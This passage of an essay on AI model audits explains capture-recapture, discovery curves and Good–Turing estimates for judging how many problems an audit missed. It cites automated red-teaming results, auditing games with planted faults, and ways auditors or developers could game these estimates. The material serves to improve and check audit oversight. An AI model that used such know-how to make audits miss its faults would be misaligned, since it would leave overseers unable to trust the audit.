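Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and count the marked ones in the next catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with bringing it to software inspection, and gives a corrected version of the formula that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. In this example the corrected estimate is about 29. With so few shared finds, the true number could plausibly be as high as 39 even if all the assumptions hold.

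The most doubtful assumption is that every problem is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 20 easy problems, each of which a team has a 60 per cent chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. Each team will find about 15 problems, about 12 of them easy, and the two teams will have seven or eight in common. The formula gives an estimate of 30 problems, but the system has 50. Problems that neither team could find don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

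Shenoy and colleagues knew the true number of faults, so their figures show how large this error might be. Their average auditor scored 21.9 per cent, and two auditors together scored 33.9 per cent, again counting partial finds as half. Two average auditors who covered all 12 projects would therefore find about 7.2 faults each and 11.2 together, with about 3.3 in common. The formula would put the total at 16, less than half of the actual 33.

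Part of the error comes from shared blind spots, because auditors who trained in the same place or use the same tools tend to overlook the same things. Even firms with different owners and staff can use the same AI model to read the transcripts. For most types of fault, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates an 8.9 per cent chance that an outside firm using a model from the developer's own family would catch and report a fault the developer had missed. The figure comes from assumptions about how much such models have in common, and nobody has measured it in real audits.

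Shared interests can have the same effect. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AEF-1 standard's conflict-of-interest rules because their check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If two evaluators both hope to work for the company, they might each leave the same embarrassing problem out of their reports, and the estimate would then be too low.

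Some mistakes make the estimate too high instead. If three of the second team's 12 problems were false alarms, the estimate should be 15 × 9 ÷ 6, or about 23. The estimate is also too high if both teams find a problem but describe it so differently that nobody notices the match. Teams that divide the work will also find few of the same problems, which makes it look as if they missed many.

Using more than two teams helps. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for some bugs being harder to find than others and some testers being more skilled. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that a suitable estimate requires at least four inspectors. Few AI developers are likely to pay for four complete audits. It would be cheaper to have four people separately examine the same small part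 of the system and divide the rest of the system among them.

The method is easy to game, because the teams only have to talk to each other. If they compared notes and had ten problems in common instead of six, the estimated total would fall to 18 problems. They would have found 17 of those, so the audit would seem to have missed only one.

In its letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. The Forum sensibly wants these organisations to cover a range of risks, but an overlap estimate requires at least two of them to examine some of the same risks without seeing each other's results.

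### Discovery curves

A single team can show whether its search was running dry by plotting the number of different problems it had found against the hours it had worked. Suppose two audits each last 100 hours and find 19 problems:

| New problems found in | Hours 1–20 | 21–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit A | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Audit B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The curves show that audit B was still finding problems almost as fast as on the first day, so it almost certainly stopped too early. Audit A's curve had nearly levelled off. A report that gave only the totals would make the audits look equally good.

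A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because it may only mean that the team has run out of methods. In Shenoy and colleagues' game, the number of full identifications stopped rising after 60 minutes, but the auditors had completely missed 74 per cent of what they could have found.

Switching methods can turn up new vulnerabilities after one method has stopped finding them. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of attacking one openly available model, using the same number of queries for each. Human experts found 12 vulnerabilities, a set of attack templates found 18, and an existing attack program found 23. The researchers' own program found 47, and kept finding new kinds after the others had levelled off. The researchers had an incentive to get the best results from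 their own program, but the model clearly had far more than the 12 vulnerabilities the experts found.

The Good–Turing estimate turns the end of the curve into a number. It gives the chance that the next test will reveal a problem nobody has seen before:

chance of something new ≈ problems seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

Suppose a team runs 2,000 test conversations and finds 14 different problems, six of them only once. The chance that the next conversation will reveal a new problem is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3 per cent. Another 1,000 conversations should reveal up to three more.

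This works because, if the 2,000 conversations were put in random order, the last one would show something new only if it contained a problem that appears in none of the other 1,999. Six conversations contain such a problem, so the chance is 6 in 2,000.

*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing. Twelve hours into one run, the chance that the next input would make the software do something new was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million. A tester can use these figures to decide whether to continue. Most new behaviour is harmless, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a security flaw.

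A certificate could include a figure for the remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certifiers set thresholds for this risk and state the conditions under which the guarantee holds. One condition is that an attacker has no more resources and no better tools than the tester had, which is hard to meet for an AI model with millions of users.

The team can record discoveries with little effort by noting when it found each problem and which tests triggered it. It also needs a consistent rule for deciding when two failures are the same problem, because counting one problem as five makes it look as if the team is still finding new problems.

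The estimate is also easy to game. If a developer runs every prompt twice, most problems that came up once will come up twice, and the estimate will drop to nearly zero. An automated attacker that keeps using one style of attack can cause the same drop, even if nobody intends it. So the estimate should count only tests that differ meaningfully from one another.

### What was tested and what wasn't

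None of these methods can reveal a problem in an area where nobody looked. To identify those areas, readers need a list of what the reviewers tested and what they left out.

Suppose an audit is meant to cover six kinds of harm in four languages, both with and without software tools. That makes 48 combinations. If the team tested 30, the report should name the other 18. Doubling the hours spent on the 30 would improve the discovery curve, but the other 18 would still be untested.

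The list should give the number of tests for each combination, because otherwise a team could run one quick prompt in each and report full coverage. It should also count everything the team tested, not only the combinations where it found a problem. Wei and colleagues define coverage as the share of their six threat categories in which at least one attack succeeded. That is a reasonable way to compare attack programs, but a very safe model would score close to zero however carefully a team tested it.

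Some of the most important gaps in testing concern when and where a model is used. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests don't cover earlier use inside the company or examine the company's own procedures, including whether its monitoring software covers every place where staff use the model.

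Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the possible scope of an audit into three levels: the model, the technical systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the governance of decisions about when to release it. These levels would make good headings for the list. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new attacks, and findings about governance to last longest. So the list should include the date and version of everything the team tested.

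A law can require only a narrow audit. According to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If an auditor complied fully with such a law and listed every test they ran, readers could at least see how little the law required.

Listing what an audit did not examine takes a few hours. The main objection is that the list may show attackers where nobody has looked. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That seems a fair compromise as long as the summary shows how much is missing.

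### Having someone repeat part of the work

A second party can check an audit without redoing all of it. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 transcripts and marks 900 of them as clean. Someone else picks 60 of the 900 at random, reads them without seeing the auditor's notes, and finds problems in three. That is 5 per cent, so the auditor probably missed problems in about 45 of the 900, although the true number could be from 9 to 125. At five minutes per transcript, the check takes five hours.

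Even a small check can be valuable. The Hugging Face investigators traced 15 messages and learned that they were probably missing most of the relevant transcripts. The second party could also rerun some of the automated tests, which would expose mistakes in the software or the scoring that rereading would not catch.

The checker should choose the 60 transcripts after the audit is complete. A company that chooses them can pick easy ones, and an auditor who knows in advance which ones the checker will read can take special care with those. A checker who tends to miss the same faults as the auditor will agree with the auditor too often, so it would help to plant a few faults in the sample.

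Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible where feasible, which would make repeat checks much easier. They also propose funding independent studies of audit quality and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. Financial auditors in the United States already answer to a body of this kind. An AI equivalent could require auditors to set aside, say, 5 per cent of every audit's budget for a repeat check.

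### How to report time

Time can still be useful in a report if readers can see what kind of time it was. A good entry would give the testing window, effort, review rate and machine budget for each task, along with who recorded the figures and why the work stopped. Here is how Alder might report its two weeks:

| Task | Window | Effort | Review rate | Machine budget | Who recorded it | Why it stopped |
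|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and running tests | Days 1–6 | 130 hours | none | 1,500 conversations, 3 million tokens | Developer's access log | Reached the token limit, with three new problems in the last 20 hours |
| Reading transcripts | Days 2–9 | 300 hours | 5 an hour | none | Alder's viewing software | Read all 1,500 |
| Writing the report | Days 9–10 | 50 hours | none | none | Staff timesheets | Deadline |

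The last column is probably the most informative. Alder's testers were still finding new problems when they ran out of tokens, so a larger token budget would probably have turned up more. If they had stopped because the last 60 hours produced nothing, the same 130 hours would be much more reassuring. A reader also needs to know whether the client ended the work early or extended it because of a serious finding.

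People are bad at estimating how long they spent on a task, as the colonoscopy studies showed, so it matters who recorded the time. Logs are more accurate than testers' own estimates but miss the time testers spend thinking away from the keyboard. Where the two differ, the report should give both.

A team that kept records from the start could fill in this table in an afternoon. An evaluator could still inflate its hours, but it would have to assign the extra hours to a task, where an implausibly slow review rate might reveal the inflation.

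Current proposals call for some of this information, and the audit cards proposed by Staufer and colleagues could hold all of it. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for openness about methods, findings, access and the terms of the evaluation, which should cover the testing window but not necessarily the hours spent on each task. Brundage and colleagues want every report to have the same structure, with sections on scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Coverage would fit under scope, but neither time nor a measured detection rate has its own section. Gomez and colleagues ask how often internal audits should take place, which is separate from how long each should last.

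*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* comes closest to calling for evidence of thoroughness. Under its audit protocol, the report should include the auditor's ability to detect faults and rate of false alarms, if anyone has measured them. Few evaluators could supply either figure today for the kind of audit they sell. An evaluator could start to estimate both by playing one auditing game a year in which an outsider chooses the faults and the clean models.
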